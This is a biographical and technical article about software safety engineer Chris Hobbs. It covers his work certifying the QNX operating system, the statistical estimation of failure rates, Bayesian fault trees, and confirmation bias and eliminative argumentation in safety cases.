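# Chris Hobbs, software safety engineer: career, publications and path to machine learning safety

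## Education and programming work before QNX

Chris Hobbs is a programmer and software safety specialist. He spent about fifteen years at QNX, a Canadian company whose operating system runs inside cars, trains and medical equipment. His job was to get that system certified for use in machines that can injure people. According to the publisher's biography in his textbook *Embedded Software Development for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026), now in its third edition, his full-time job at QNX ended in February 2024. Since then he has worked as a consultant and as a Visiting Researcher at the University of Waterloo in Ontario. *SSS26 Programme Draft V55* (2026), the timetable for the annual symposium of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, lists his affiliation as Farmhall. Much of his recent writing and speaking concerns systems too complex for their builders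 to understand fully, including those that use machine learning.

### What a software safety engineer does

Hobbs calls a system safety-critical if it could damage a human being or the environment. Aircraft, nuclear reactors and pacemakers are the obvious examples, but in a 2022 interview with the engineer Elecia White, published as Embedded's *Paint the Iceberg Yellow*, he preferred two more ordinary ones. Newer soft drinks machines mix each drink to order instead of handing out cans. Caffeine is one of the ingredients, and a software fault that dispenses too much of it could poison the customer. A robot vacuum cleaner left running while its owners sleep relies on software to stop it at the top of the stairs. If it goes over the edge, it could kill a child at the bottom.

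Hobbs also described devices on the seabed beneath North Sea oil rigs that cut the pipe and seal the well if the pressure gets too high. Their software may have to run for 30 or 40 years without attention, because replacing it is extremely difficult and expensive. Recovering a sealed well costs many millions of dollars, so firing for no reason is also a serious failure, though not as bad as failing to fire when needed.

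Work on a system of this kind starts with a hazard and risk analysis, which Hobbs explained with an iceberg. The iceberg is the hazard, and the risk is that a ship runs into it. If the engineers decide to make the iceberg easier to see by painting it yellow, an idea he granted was silly, then "The iceberg must be yellow" becomes a safety requirement, which somebody has to carry out and somebody has to check. A residual risk remains because yellow paint doesn't help at night. The vocabulary is less settled than the method, and some standards call the collision itself the "hazard". To find the hazards, the team brainstorms around fixed keywords such as "none", "too early" and "too late", asking, for example, what happens if the camera's data arrives too late or if there is no memory left.

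None of this makes a system perfectly safe, and Hobbs argued in *When Are Software Systems Safe Enough?* (2015), the report of a lecture at Carleton University in Ottawa, that no system can be. A car that never moves is safe and useless. The engineer has to show that the risk is low enough, and Hobbs described three common ways of deciding what that means:

- **As low as reasonably practical (ALARP).** Society treats some risks as unacceptable and others as broadly acceptable. Between the two, developers weigh the cost of reducing a risk against the benefit, often by putting a money value on a human life.
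- **Globalement au moins aussi bon (GAMAB), French for "overall at least as good".** A new system must carry no more risk overall than an equivalent system already in use.
- **Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM).** The starting point is the existing chance of accidental death in a given country, and a new system may add only a set amount to it.

GAMAB suits a new signalling system that replaces an old one, but it is little help for a product with no predecessor. MEM can produce different results in different countries.

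### Standards and certification

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system's electronics and software working correctly. For the vacuum cleaner, it covers the sensor that detects the edge of the stairs and the code that stops the wheels. A gate at the top of the stairs would also protect the child, but it is not part of functional safety. Certification is an assessor's formal finding that a product, or the process that produced it, meets a safety standard.

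Four standards recur in Hobbs's work. IEC 61508 covers industrial electronic systems in general and is the basis for many of the others. ISO 26262 applies to road vehicles, EN 50128 to railway software and IEC 62304 to medical device software. An operating system can be used in any of these fields, so a company like QNX has to satisfy several standards at once. Hobbs complained to White that each standard uses its terms differently.

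IEC 61508 grades products by safety integrity level (SIL), and each level sets a maximum rate of dangerous failure. For a system in continuous use, SIL 3 means fewer than one such failure in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. One device running day and night would take more than 1,100 years to reach 10 million hours. But if a million cars each ran the same software for an hour a day, a failure rate at the limit would mean a dangerous failure about every ten days.

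Most safety standards are prescriptive, which means they list the techniques developers should or should not use. Hobbs puts IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and EN 50128 in this group. They mark techniques as not recommended, recommended or highly recommended, and a developer who skips a highly recommended one has to justify the omission and show that the substitute is better. His main objection, he told White, is that a standard takes 10 to 15 years to arrive and then requires people to use techniques that are just as old.

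Under a goal-based standard, developers choose their own techniques and must argue that the result is safe enough. That argument and its supporting evidence make up the safety case. Hobbs thinks this approach is more honest, though he admits that it is harder for everyone because neither the developer nor the assessor has a checklist. He also acknowledges that prescriptive standards are good guidelines for newcomers, such as a medical start-up that has just come out of a university with software written by students who left long ago.

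In the 2015 lecture, Hobbs estimated that safety-critical development takes only 10% more effort than development to a "professional" standard. This is one practitioner's estimate, and it depends heavily on the baseline. He added that many companies work well below a professional standard, and for them the extra effort looks large. The lecture report also cites a 2009 paper by Lloyd and Reeve on 16 companies that had sought certification. Of the attempts that had reached an outcome, a quarter had succeeded, and more than half of the companies failed because they never finished the process. The sample is small, but it suggests that finishing the process was as much of an obstacle as the engineering.

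### A mathematical philosopher in computing

Almost all public information about Hobbs's life before QNX comes from the short biographies that accompany his books, articles and talks. He or his publishers probably wrote most of them. The name is common, but one biography, Electronic Design's *Chris Hobbs*, lists the degree, the early books and the QNX job together, so they belong to the same man. QNX's website has a German version of that biography with the white paper *The Dangers of Over-Engineering a Safe System*.

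According to the Electronic Design note, Hobbs took an honours B.Sc. in Pure Mathematics and Mathematical Philosophy at Queen Mary and Westfield College, University of London. Mathematical philosophy is the study of what numbers and proofs are, and what makes a mathematical statement true. In the blog post *Developing software for safety-critical systems?* (2015), a QNX colleague called Hobbs the only person he knew with such a degree. The degree's date is not in any of the notes. Hobbs had been programming for more than a decade when two older colleges merged to form Queen Mary and Westfield in 1989. He presumably studied at one of those two colleges, and the note uses the later name.

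There were few jobs for mathematical philosophers, and Hobbs "fell enthusiastically into computer programming", according to the speaker note for the 2015 lecture. It says he had been a programmer for 40 years, which puts the start at about 1975, and had avoided management positions the whole time. He seems to have kept this up, since he told White in 2022 that he was a programmer who worked all day in Ada, Python and C.

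In the late 1980s, Hobbs was first challenged about the safety of a software system he was working on, and the subject has interested him ever since, according to the speaker note for his 2025 keynote at ETAPS, a European gathering of software researchers. The note does not identify the system or the person who raised the challenge. None of the four standards described above existed yet. The first parts of IEC 61508 appeared in 1998, and ISO 26262 followed in 2011. Aviation already had its own software guidance, but most industries had no general standard for software safety.

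These notes include no employer or project from before Hobbs joined QNX in about 2009, so there is very little detail about more than thirty years of his work. The best clues are in a technical book he published towards the end of that period.

### The early books

*A Practical Approach to WBEM/CIM Management* came out on 11 February 2004. It deals with managing large networks, where equipment from different manufacturers reports faults and takes commands in different ways. Web-Based Enterprise Management (WBEM) is a set of standards for managing all of this equipment in one way, and the Common Information Model (CIM) supplies the shared vocabulary. The *CIM Interop Model White Paper* (2003) from DMTF, the industry body that maintains both, defines CIM as a conceptual model for describing computing and business entities.

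An engineer first describes a device in CIM's terms. A network port, for example, might have a speed and a status. A small program called a provider then links the description to the real hardware. When an operator's software requests the port's status, the WBEM server passes the request to the provider and returns the answer in the same form, whoever built the port.

The WBEM standards were still changing when Hobbs wrote about them. According to Cover Pages, a news site on markup languages, the DMTF had issued final versions of three WBEM specifications only in March 2003. Hobbs therefore kept mainly to the parts that were already standardised and that differed little between implementations. He took his coding examples from openPegasus, a freely available WBEM server.

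Hobbs wrote in the book that much of his work was with carriers, the companies that own long-distance telecommunications networks. He borrowed heavily in the appendix, *Installing openPegasus*, from a guide that Nortel Networks, the Canadian telecommunications manufacturer, had released into the public domain in October 2002. Anyone was free to use the guide, so his use of it does not establish that he worked for Nortel.

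The telecommunications work helps explain how he later described his speciality. Carriers set strict requirements for availability, which is whether a system gives an answer at all. Reliability is whether the answer is correct. The Electronic Design note calls his speciality "sufficiently-available" software, meaning software that meets a customer's availability and reliability needs with the least development effort. An author note at the Australian bookseller Abbey's, which also lists his safety textbook, instead uses "Sufficiently Dependable Software". The change of word fits a move from telephone networks to safety. A network that gives no answer has failed its callers, but Hobbs told his 2015 audience that for some safety-critical systems, no answer is safer than one that may be wrong. He added that engineers have far more techniques for assessing availability than reliability, so a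 background in keeping networks running would have prepared him for only part of safety work.

Hobbs returned to his degree subject in *The Largest Number Smaller Than Five* (2007), which he self-published through Lulu. The book is for teenagers, whom the synopsis describes as "teenagers of all ages from 10 to 90". It assumes very little prior knowledge, introduces advanced mathematical ideas, casts doubt on the truth of much mathematics and asks questions that nobody can yet answer. The title is a puzzle. Among whole numbers the answer is 4, but once fractions are allowed there is no answer, because for any number *x* below 5, (*x* + 5)/2 is larger than *x* and still smaller than 5. The number 4.999…, with the nines repeating forever, is not an answer either, because it equals 5 in standard arithmetic.

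Hobbs is also a flying instructor, and his aviation books form a separate series with a separate publisher. The earliest listed in his author notes, *Learning to Fly in Canada* (2000), came out before any of his technical books. *Flying Beyond: The Canadian Commercial Pilot Textbook* was in print by June 2015, when a QNX colleague mentioned it, and its second edition dates from 2019, according to the IIoT World speaker note *Chris Hobbs, Software Safety Specialist, BlackBerry QNX*. Several of the flying books have had new editions to keep up with changes in aviation regulations and practices.

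## Certifying an operating system at QNX, and the textbook

In the 2022 Embedded interview, Hobbs said he had joined QNX 13 years earlier, in about 2009. His earliest known paper for the company, *Fault Tree Analysis with Bayesian Belief Networks for Safety-Critical Software* (2010), fits that date. He worked in the group that develops the kernel, the core of an operating system, which divides the processor's time among programs and responds to signals from the hardware. His job titles included kernel developer, senior developer for safe systems and software safety consultant. He was a full-time employee until February 2024.

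### What QNX makes, and why customers want it certified

QNX dates from 1980 and is based in Ottawa. BlackBerry, then a phone maker, bought it in 2010. QNX's main product is a real-time operating system, one that responds to events within a predictable time. The kernel is deliberately small. Device drivers, file systems and network software run outside it as separate programs, so a crash in one need not bring down the others. BlackBerry QNX counted more than 235 million vehicles with its software by 2024, and its other customers included makers of industrial controls and robots.

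Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration approve medical devices as a whole, and Hobbs thought they were right to. In *Building Functional Safety into Complex Software Systems, Part I*, a QNX white paper from 2011, he pointed out that a patient would want a pacemaker assessed again even if the manufacturer had changed only the battery. But approving the whole device means that the manufacturer needs evidence about every part, including an operating system that somebody else wrote.

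Hobbs considered the alternatives. Few projects have the time or skill to write an operating system from scratch, and a new one has no record of use. An ordinary commercial system may have a long record, but its source code and failure history are usually secret. Both are public for Linux, but its development process is neither clearly defined nor well documented. Linux may also contain functions the device never uses, which IEC 61508 discourages. A certified operating system comes with an independent assessment of the product and its development process, and a manual that states the conditions for safe use.

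This was also a sales argument. By 2011 QNX had a version of its kernel certified to SIL 3 under IEC 61508, and the white paper advertises the certification. Later versions were certified for road vehicles at the strictest level of ISO 26262 and for the highest-risk class of medical device software under IEC 62304.

### Assessors, customers and students

Much of the certification work was record-keeping. Assessors expect to trace each safety requirement through the design to specific lines of code and the tests that check them. Hobbs called the table of these links "really, really, really boring". His team wrote its documents in LaTeX, a typesetting system that uses plain text files, and put structured comments in them. At the end of a project, a short Python program read the comments and produced the table.

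QNX did some of the work only to satisfy the standard. For several years it argued to its assessors that one recommended technique was useless. Eventually arguing became more trouble than using the technique, so the company hired some students to carry it out and meet the requirement. Hobbs told the story as an example of what is wrong with prescriptive standards, not as a criticism of the assessors. In *Ten truths about building safe embedded software systems* (2013), he and his QNX colleague Yi Zheng advised developers to involve assessors early and ask, before collecting any evidence, whether the planned argument would satisfy them.

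Hobbs helped customers with their own products. BlackBerry's *About Chris Hobbs* says he advised some of the largest industrial control and automotive companies on certification. When he lectured at Carleton in October 2015, he had recently worked on railway signals, robots that perform hip surgery, industrial robots that share a workspace with people, and undersea drill-heads.

One customer planned to run two different operating systems on two different makes of processor, because processors have design faults. Hobbs thought the second make was probably unnecessary. He divides bugs into Bohrbugs, which appear every time under the same conditions, and Heisenbugs, which are intermittent and tend to vanish when an engineer looks for them. He said that most processor faults that matter in practice are Heisenbugs, and that two identical chips are unlikely to suffer the same one at the same moment.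 The last processor Bohrbug he could remember was in the Pentium chip that got some divisions wrong in the mid-1990s.

He also taught a course on building safety-critical software. One of his demonstrations used a deliberately bad program with a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two tasks runs first. He rewrote it in Rust, a language designed to prevent many such errors, and the compiler rejected it. When he repeated the demonstration in front of a class a couple of months later, the compiler had changed and accepted the program. He concluded that Rust was promising but not yet stable enough for this work. QNX's operating system is written in C, which IEC 61508 advises against unless developers keep to a restricted subset and check the code with analysis tools.

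Universities taught very little of this. Hobbs once asked a room of academics which of them taught safety-critical embedded programming, and only one, from the University of Waterloo, raised a hand. Hobbs later became a Visiting Researcher there.

### The limits of testing

Hobbs gave the Carleton lecture shortly after the first edition of his textbook came out. Besides presenting the three tests of acceptable risk and the estimate of 10% extra effort, he stated bluntly, "We can no longer test software to ensure that it is working properly." He cited the international standard on software testing, according to which nobody can test a complex system exhaustively and testing is a form of sampling.

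His 2011 white paper illustrates the problem with a lift in a three-storey building. The controller can send the lift up or down and open or close the door on each floor. A tester might check that no door opens unless the lift is behind it, and the design could pass. But the design doesn't require the controller to ever open a door, so the lift can carry a passenger up and down forever. Testers find this fault only if they think to check that every journey ends.

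If testing is sampling, then statistics can show how much a run of successful tests is worth. In *Building Functional Safety into Complex Software Systems, Part II*, also from 2011, Hobbs gave the usual formula:

*M* = 1 − (1 − 1/*h*)^*N*

Here *N* is the number of randomly chosen tests the system has passed without a failure, 1/*h* is the acceptable chance of failure each time the system has to act, and *M* is the confidence. For one failure in 10,000 and 99.5% confidence, *N* is about 53,000. If a test fails, the team has to correct the fault and start again. Hobbs called one failure in 10,000 the SIL 3 requirement for a system that acts only occasionally, which seems to be a slip. In IEC 61508 it is the limit for SIL 4, as he assumed in his 2013 QNX white paper on over-engineering. The SIL 3 limit is one in 1,000, which takes about 5,300 tests at the same confidence.

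Running that many tests is often possible. Hobbs thought the main difficulty was choosing them, because the formula works only if the tests are a fair sample of what the system will meet in use.

### Estimating a failure rate

When Hobbs arrived, QNX also had a product with a long history and careful logs of its hours of operation and reported failures. Because an operating system's job is to respond to events, he and his colleagues decided that it can fail in only three ways. It can miss an event, perhaps because it is overloaded. It can detect the event but handle it wrongly. Or it can handle the event correctly but corrupt its own internal state, so that it fails on a later one. They then went through the logs to see how often each kind of failure happened and whether the numbers rose or fell with each release.

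The standard way to turn such records into a failure rate assumes that failures arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is then e^(−λ*T*). SIL 3 requires λ to be below 10⁻⁷. To claim that with 95% confidence, the developers need a failure-free run so long that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of achieving it. Setting e^(−λ*T*) equal to 0.05 gives *T* ≈ 3/λ, or 3 × 10⁷ hours. One device would take about 3,400 years to accumulate those hours, while a million cars that each used the software for an hour a day would take a month. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁷ hours.

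All of this assumes that somebody reports every failure. Hobbs told White that QNX software was almost certainly in her car radio, and that if the radio froze she would turn it off and on again without telling anyone. If users report only one failure in ten, then 3 × 10⁷ hours without a report support a limit of only 10⁻⁶ per hour, the limit for SIL 2. Claiming SIL 3 would then take 3 × 10⁸ hours. If users report only one failure in a hundred, the original 3 × 10⁷ hours support a limit of only 10⁻⁵ per hour, the limit for SIL 1.

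QNX did not know what fraction of failures it heard about, so it could not simply correct for the missing ones. Failures in a train or a hospital probably produce more reports than failures in a radio, but that is a judgement and does not come from the logs. Hobbs also asked whether QNX should record one failure or a million if the radio failed in every car in the world. The formula does not settle this, because it treats failures as independent.

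### Fault trees that run in both directions

Hobbs used a Bayesian fault tree to combine this evidence. An ordinary fault tree starts with an unwanted event at the top, such as a system failure, and branches down into the faults that could cause it. The branches usually join through strict rules, such as "if either of these happens, the system fails". In the Bayesian version, each link carries a probability, so engineers can combine hard evidence, such as failure counts, with softer evidence, such as an expert's opinion of the development process. Hobbs's 2010 paper applied the method to one part of the safety assessment of QNX's kernel.

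As an example with invented numbers, suppose that in a million hours a system misses six events, mishandles three and corrupts its state once, and that these faults lead to a dangerous failure 10%, 20% and 80% of the time, respectively. Working upwards from the faults, the engineer expects 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.8, or two dangerous failures per million hours. Working downwards from a dangerous failure that has already happened, the engineer finds a 0.8/2, or 40%, chance that corrupted state caused it, which makes the rarest fault the most likely cause. The engineer can also change one number at a time to see which improvement would help most. Halving the missed events would cut dangerous failures by 15%, and halving the cases of corrupted state would cut them by 20%.

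A tree like this makes the assumptions visible, and its users can test how much each one matters. It cannot recover failures that nobody reported, so somebody still has to estimate what fraction went unreported, and the accuracy of the answer depends on that estimate.

### Does software fail at random?

These calculations treat failures as random, and Hobbs complained that many standards assume software does not fail randomly, "which of course it does". The assumption is understandable because hardware wears out at unpredictable moments, while a mistake in a program is there from the start, and the same program in exactly the same state will always do the same thing.

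Hobbs answers that a modern system is practically never in exactly the same state twice. Many tasks run at once with varying timing, the processor comes with twenty or more pages of known faults, and radiation sometimes flips a bit in memory. The mistake in the code is permanent, but the combination of circumstances that triggers it occurs unpredictably. This is a good reason to describe failures with probabilities, but it does not show that the failure rate is constant or that a rate measured in one product will hold in another.

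Peter Ladkin (2025), in the mailing-list post *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, raised a stronger objection to using statistics for very low failure rates. He cited 1993 work by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini that, by his reading, showed that statistical evaluation cannot establish in advance that a system meets SIL 2, 3 or 4. It can show this only afterwards, usually after years or decades of use. Derek Jones, whom Ladkin was answering, read the same paper more mildly, as a warning that the work required may cost too much or take too long. Ladkin and Jones were discussing another group's project, not Hobbs's work.

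The difference between the two readings hardly matters before a product's release, since nobody can run a test for 3,400 years. Hobbs was mostly working with records of software already in use, which Ladkin's version allows. The weak point is applying an old record to a new release or a new machine, and Hobbs's 2011 white paper includes the best-known example. The Ariane 5 rocket used guidance software that had flown successfully on Ariane 4. The new rocket accelerated faster, the unchanged software failed, and the rocket broke up 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Hobbs concluded that software can "wear out" when its surroundings change. He also wrote that no single method of checking is sufficient, so he would not have rested a safety claim on field records alone.

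### Four symposium papers

While at QNX, Hobbs regularly presented papers at the SCSC's annual symposium. One, from 2015, is about confirmation bias in safety cases, and four others deal more directly with engineering.

In *Balancing Safety, Security and Functionality* (2012), Akramul Azim and Hobbs treated the three aims in the title as conflicting, so the designer has to make a system safe and secure enough while keeping it useful. Hobbs (2013) presented the paper in Bristol that February. Years later he told White that he sometimes thought of safety standards as "usefulness standards", because they let engineers make a safe system useful. His white paper on over-engineering describes how the aims can interact. If a faulty sensor keeps stopping a train by reporting an open door, staff may bypass it to keep the train running, so excessive caution makes the train more dangerous.

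*Compiler or Compilation Validation?*, which the SCSC lists under January 2014, is about compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for the processor. A faulty compiler can turn correct source code into a dangerous product. As the title suggests, developers can try to show that the compiler is trustworthy in general, or check the particular translation that goes into their product.

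*Software Handling of Hardware Errors* (2017) describes a software architecture that gives a system adjustable protection against random hardware and software errors. Hobbs had worked through part of this problem in the over-engineering paper, using an imaginary driverless train in Bolivia. La Paz and El Alto are so high that about eleven times as many neutrons from cosmic rays, which can flip bits, pass through a memory chip there as in Rome. The train has two processors and stops unless both agree that it is safe to continue.

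Hobbs found that the obvious remedy, a program that searches the memory for errors, made practically no difference to the safety of the simulated train. The program needed about 23 hours to check two gigabytes, and the memory's own error-detecting circuits would normally find a problem long before that. Nobody can measure how many memory errors go undetected, so for the simulation Hobbs assumed that they occur at a tenth of the rate of errors that the hardware detects but cannot correct.

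In a 2021 paper, Hobbs and his QNX colleague Waqar Ahmed moved from measuring past failures to predicting future ones. A preprint appeared in January as *Using Bayesian Modelling to Predict Software Incidents*, and the symposium version in February as *Using Bayesian Modelling to Predict Software Defects*. They argued that traditional fault analysis works less well when a system depends mainly on software. It may work worst of all for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the study of dangers that arise even when every component behaves as designed.

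They used a Bayesian network to predict how many bugs would appear in the field, building on work by Norman Fenton and Martin Neil. In *Using Bayesian Networks to Predict Software Defects and Reliability*, Fenton, Neil and David Marquez explain that such networks can include the causes of defects and combine measurements with qualitative judgements. If testers find few bugs, the code may be good or the testing may be poor. A bug count alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a network that also includes the difficulty of the task and the effort spent on testing can be used to estimate how likely each one is.

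Hobbs and Ahmed described their results as early and said QNX was still evaluating whether the method was appropriate. When Hobbs told White about the project a year later, he called it interesting but gave no figures for the accuracy of its predictions. These accounts are better evidence of what QNX was trying than of whether the method works.

### The textbook

Hobbs's *Embedded Software Development for Safety-Critical Systems* began as the course text for a QNX training module. His colleague Paul Leroux announced the 358-page book in *Developing software for safety-critical systems?* in June 2015, with publication due on 1 September. Hobbs wrote it for people who already know how to develop embedded software (software built into a device) but are starting their first safety-critical project. They have to learn unfamiliar methods and justify their work to an outside assessor.

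The first edition follows a project from background and planning, through architectural patterns and design validation, to coding and verification. Appendices introduce Bayesian networks and Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram. Hobbs used mostly open-source tools in his examples and chose references that readers could usually download for free. He describes the disadvantages as well as the advantages of the techniques that the standards recommend.

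The second edition came out on 9 August 2019, with 385 pages. Its list of standards adds EN 50657, which covers software on board trains, to the four that the first edition named. The third edition, dated 2026, has 372 pages and keeps the same general order over 21 chapters. The part on architectural patterns is now called "Design Patterns" and includes a chapter on expecting the unexpected. Fault trees and software failure rates each have their own chapter.

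The second edition of the textbook has a chapter on Markov models, which describe a system as a set of states, such as "working", "running on the backup" and "failed", with a fixed probability of moving from each state to another. White was surprised to find the method there, and Hobbs said modern systems are not deterministic enough for it to be particularly useful. Markov models are already probabilistic, so he presumably meant that a modern system does not settle into a few known states with steady rates of moving between them. He had included the method because the standards require it, and he added, "Maybe it won't be in the third edition," but he kept it in that edition as chapter 11.

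## Safety cases, standards committees and guidance

Engineers need an argument, called a safety case, to show from failure rates, fault trees and test results that a product is safe. From 2015 Hobbs wrote repeatedly about how engineers build safety cases and about a weakness in the way many of them do it.

### Confirmation bias

By 2015, railway developers had needed safety cases for years, ISO 26262 required them for road vehicles, and makers of medical devices increasingly had to produce them. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), Hobbs cited research showing that confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible to keep out of a safety case. He ran an experiment to test whether the notation engineers use affects the structure of their argument.

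His main concern was Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A GSN diagram has a claim at the top, usually that the product is safe enough, and branches down through smaller claims to the evidence. An engineer who fills in the diagram is therefore trying to support a conclusion that is already stated. Hobbs later cited his experiment as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias.

He also cited the official review of the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, complained that safety cases tend to give "the answer that the customer or designer wants".

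Hobbs demonstrates the bias with an exercise. He shows people the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and says he has written down a rule for the next one, which they can discover by proposing numbers. They usually try 12, 14 and 16, learn that all three work, and wrongly guess that the rule is even numbers. They then try 18, 20 and 22 and suggest "plus two", which is also wrong. Some of his customers have gone past 40 before somebody proposes 137, to be awkward, and learns that it works too. The rule is only that each number must be larger than the last.

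Every even number they tried fitted both their rule and his, so they couldn't tell from his "yes" whether their rule was right. They needed to try a number that broke their own rule. The psychologist Peter Wason published the original version of this experiment in 1960, and Hobbs traces the idea back to Francis Bacon in the seventeenth century.

*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a February 2014 post on a system safety mailing list, argues that the term "confirmation bias" hardly applies to safety cases. It gives the term a narrower meaning, in which people act on a belief, experience the world as if it were true, and believe it more strongly for that reason alone. On this view, if the world behaves as if the safety case is true, the developers have achieved their aim. That may be the right use of the term, but Hobbs was worried about how engineers search for evidence, and a one-sided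 search can miss a fault that has not yet hurt anyone.

### Asking for evidence of danger

QNX prepared a safety case for its operating system in 2010 and in every year from 2012 to 2016. Each time, it wrote the argument both in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the outside auditors expected, and as a Bayesian network. QNX's own safety engineers wanted the network because GSN gave them little room to express doubt or to show that one piece of evidence mattered more than another. All six safety cases satisfied the auditors.

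*Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) describes how QNX switched to eliminative argumentation for the 2018 certification. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed the method at the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt", so confidence grows as engineers identify and eliminate doubts. QNX asked its staff to argue that the system was unsafe, then tried to defeat each argument.

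Most of the doubts proved unfounded, but the exercise exposed more than twenty problems that the earlier safety cases had missed. In the 2022 interview Hobbs put the number at "25 or so". QNX fixed the trivial ones immediately. Others would take longer to fix, so the company sent thirteen concession requests to its certification body, TÜV Rheinland. In each, it admitted that it was not fully following some paragraph of ISO 26262 and set out a plan to correct this.

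One problem concerned an automatic check of the source code. Programmers had to publish the results whenever they put a change out for review. In earlier years they had said they followed this rule, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews had supported this. This time they were asked whether they could think of any occasion when somebody had not followed it, and some could. When a reviewer asked for corrections, the programmer did not always publish new results with the corrected code. Those who knew of this had worried about it for some time but had never thought it serious enough to report.

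The team also found that QNX did not always send customers its list of safety-related bugs on schedule. In fault injection tests, testers deliberately introduced errors into the running kernel, but the team could not show that these errors were representative of the random ones in real use. QNX therefore began making the tests more realistic.

Hobbs conceded that ordinary audits could have found all three problems. Nobody ran the old method alongside the new one in 2018, so the count does not show how much of the improvement came from eliminative argumentation and how much from a determined second look. But the old approach had already had six chances, and the code-check example gives a believable reason why it failed. Hobbs also reported that reversing the question exposed design and implementation faults, though his three worked examples are about procedures and testing. QNX saved a good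 deal of work by no longer preparing the Bayesian version.

### Argument first, evidence second

Hobbs wants the team to agree on the argument before anyone collects evidence for it. He showed White how this works with a small GSN diagram. The claim at the top was that the product is sufficiently safe for deployment, provided that customers use it as the safety manual specifies. Four claims supported it:

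- The developers have identified the hazards and risks.
- They have adequately mitigated them.
- Customers have enough information to use the product safely.
- The developers followed a controlled process.

Each of these branches into further claims. The third, for example, includes a claim that if a customer reports a bug in 25 years' time, the company will be able to reproduce it.

The team shows this diagram, still without evidence, to everyone who will have to accept the safety case, and asks whether the argument would convince them if the evidence existed. They usually ask for something more, and the team adds it before starting to look for evidence.

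A claim lower in the diagram is that the remaining risks are acceptable. It depends on the company having a plan to track new risks if a customer uses the product somewhere unexpected. The obvious evidence is the plan itself, which Hobbs starts to challenge by asking whether anybody has approved it, whether anybody has ever used it, and whether the engineers know about it.

Eliminative argumentation distinguishes three kinds of doubt. A *rebutting* doubt is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a new risk at a customer's site that nobody tracked. An *undermining* doubt is about the evidence, such as whether a document is an old draft. An *undercutting* doubt is a reason to think the evidence, even if sound, is not enough to support the claim. For example, an approved plan is not much use if the engineers have never heard of it. In a similar example from Hobbs's paper, records can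 prove that programmers took a course, but a course on C two years ago may not have prepared them to write C++.

### Doubt in the GSN standard

Hobbs told White that his team took its findings to the bodies behind GSN. "And now that doubt has been added to the standard," he said. The dates are consistent with his account, as the SCSC's Assurance Case Working Group, which maintains GSN, issued *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* on 4 May 2021, nearly two years after Hobbs's paper on the QNX work. The group's slides, *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), describe a new notation for challenges. An engineer can draw a dashed arrow from a counter-argument to any claim, piece of evidence or link, and put a cross through whatever the challenge defeats. The notation can represent all the kinds of doubt that QNX had used. Previously,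 GSN users could give a doubtful claim a yellow background, but the notation could not handle the consequences of the doubt.

The slides connect the change to Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias and do not mention Hobbs or QNX. Other people had made similar proposals. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein had published their method in 2013, and Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, had argued that certification should try to show that a system is unsafe. QNX's results may well have helped to persuade the working group, but the idea did not originate with Hobbs, and his 2019 paper credits Goodenough and his colleagues with the method.

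The working group did not go as far as Leveson. In *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) it warned that a safety case covering only a system's dangers would be biased in the other direction, and it suggested a definition that includes both safe and unsafe characteristics. It added that a safety case can succeed even if it fails to establish its main claim, because people need to know when a product is not ready.

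Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, of the University of York, also accepted in 2020 that the risk of confirmation bias was a credible objection to safety cases. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Hawkins expected better processes to help more than new notations or tools. QNX's experience is consistent with this view. Its programmers admitted the gap in the code checks because somebody asked them a different question, and a new symbol in the diagram would not have been enough to make them admit it.

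### UL 4600 and the committees

Hobbs has worked on both formal standards and guidance. An assessor can check a product against a formal standard such as IEC 61508 or UL 4600, and a customer or regulator may require compliance. Guidance is optional advice for engineers. The GSN Community Standard is a standard in a more limited sense, because it defines a notation and good practice for using it but does not set a required level of safety for a product.

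The 2025 ETAPS speaker note lists Hobbs as a stakeholder in the technical committee for UL 4600. Stakeholders in UL committees can normally propose and comment on changes but do not vote. He has a larger role at the SCSC, where, according to the publisher's biography in his textbook, he has been a member of two working groups, on assurance cases (a broader term that includes safety cases) and complex systems, and edits the documents being created for both. The complex-systems group issued its first guidance in January 2025 and a second version in February 2026, according to the SCSC publication list.

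UL 4600 is a goal-based standard for autonomous products, especially self-driving cars. UL, an American safety organisation, first published it in 2020. It includes awkward situations for developers to consider. In one that Hobbs described, a building is on fire and somebody outside has used a phone to call their car. To reach its owner, the car has to drive on the wrong side of the road, around fire engines, hoses and a crowd.

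No list of such situations can be complete. Hobbs gave the example of an aircraft landing on the road in front of a car. Any particular car is very unlikely to encounter this, but over ten years some car somewhere will. Developers have to decide whether to use some of every car's limited memory to prepare for an event that perhaps one of them will face.

Hobbs prefers goal-based standards largely because the alternatives are old. When he spoke to White in 2022, the current edition of IEC 61508 was 12 years old. He said that many standards committee members had developed software even earlier, when a processor had a single core and ran one task to completion, so they were prescribing techniques for machines that engineers no longer used.

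A goal-based standard removes the checklist and depends heavily on the imagination of the people making the argument. Hobbs's wife has told him that he needs someone who is not a software engineer to think up the difficult cases, because engineers are "not sufficiently imaginative", and he agreed.

### Using the safety case earlier

Two papers in the SCSC's February 2024 symposium proceedings apply these ideas to everyday work. In *The Safety Case as a Process Driver*, Hobbs describes a Canadian flight school. Student pilots have to taxi, fly and refuel aircraft by themselves, so the school wrote a safety case for its own procedures and used it to generate much of its safety management system. It then treated incident reports as "defeaters", doubts that might defeat a claim.

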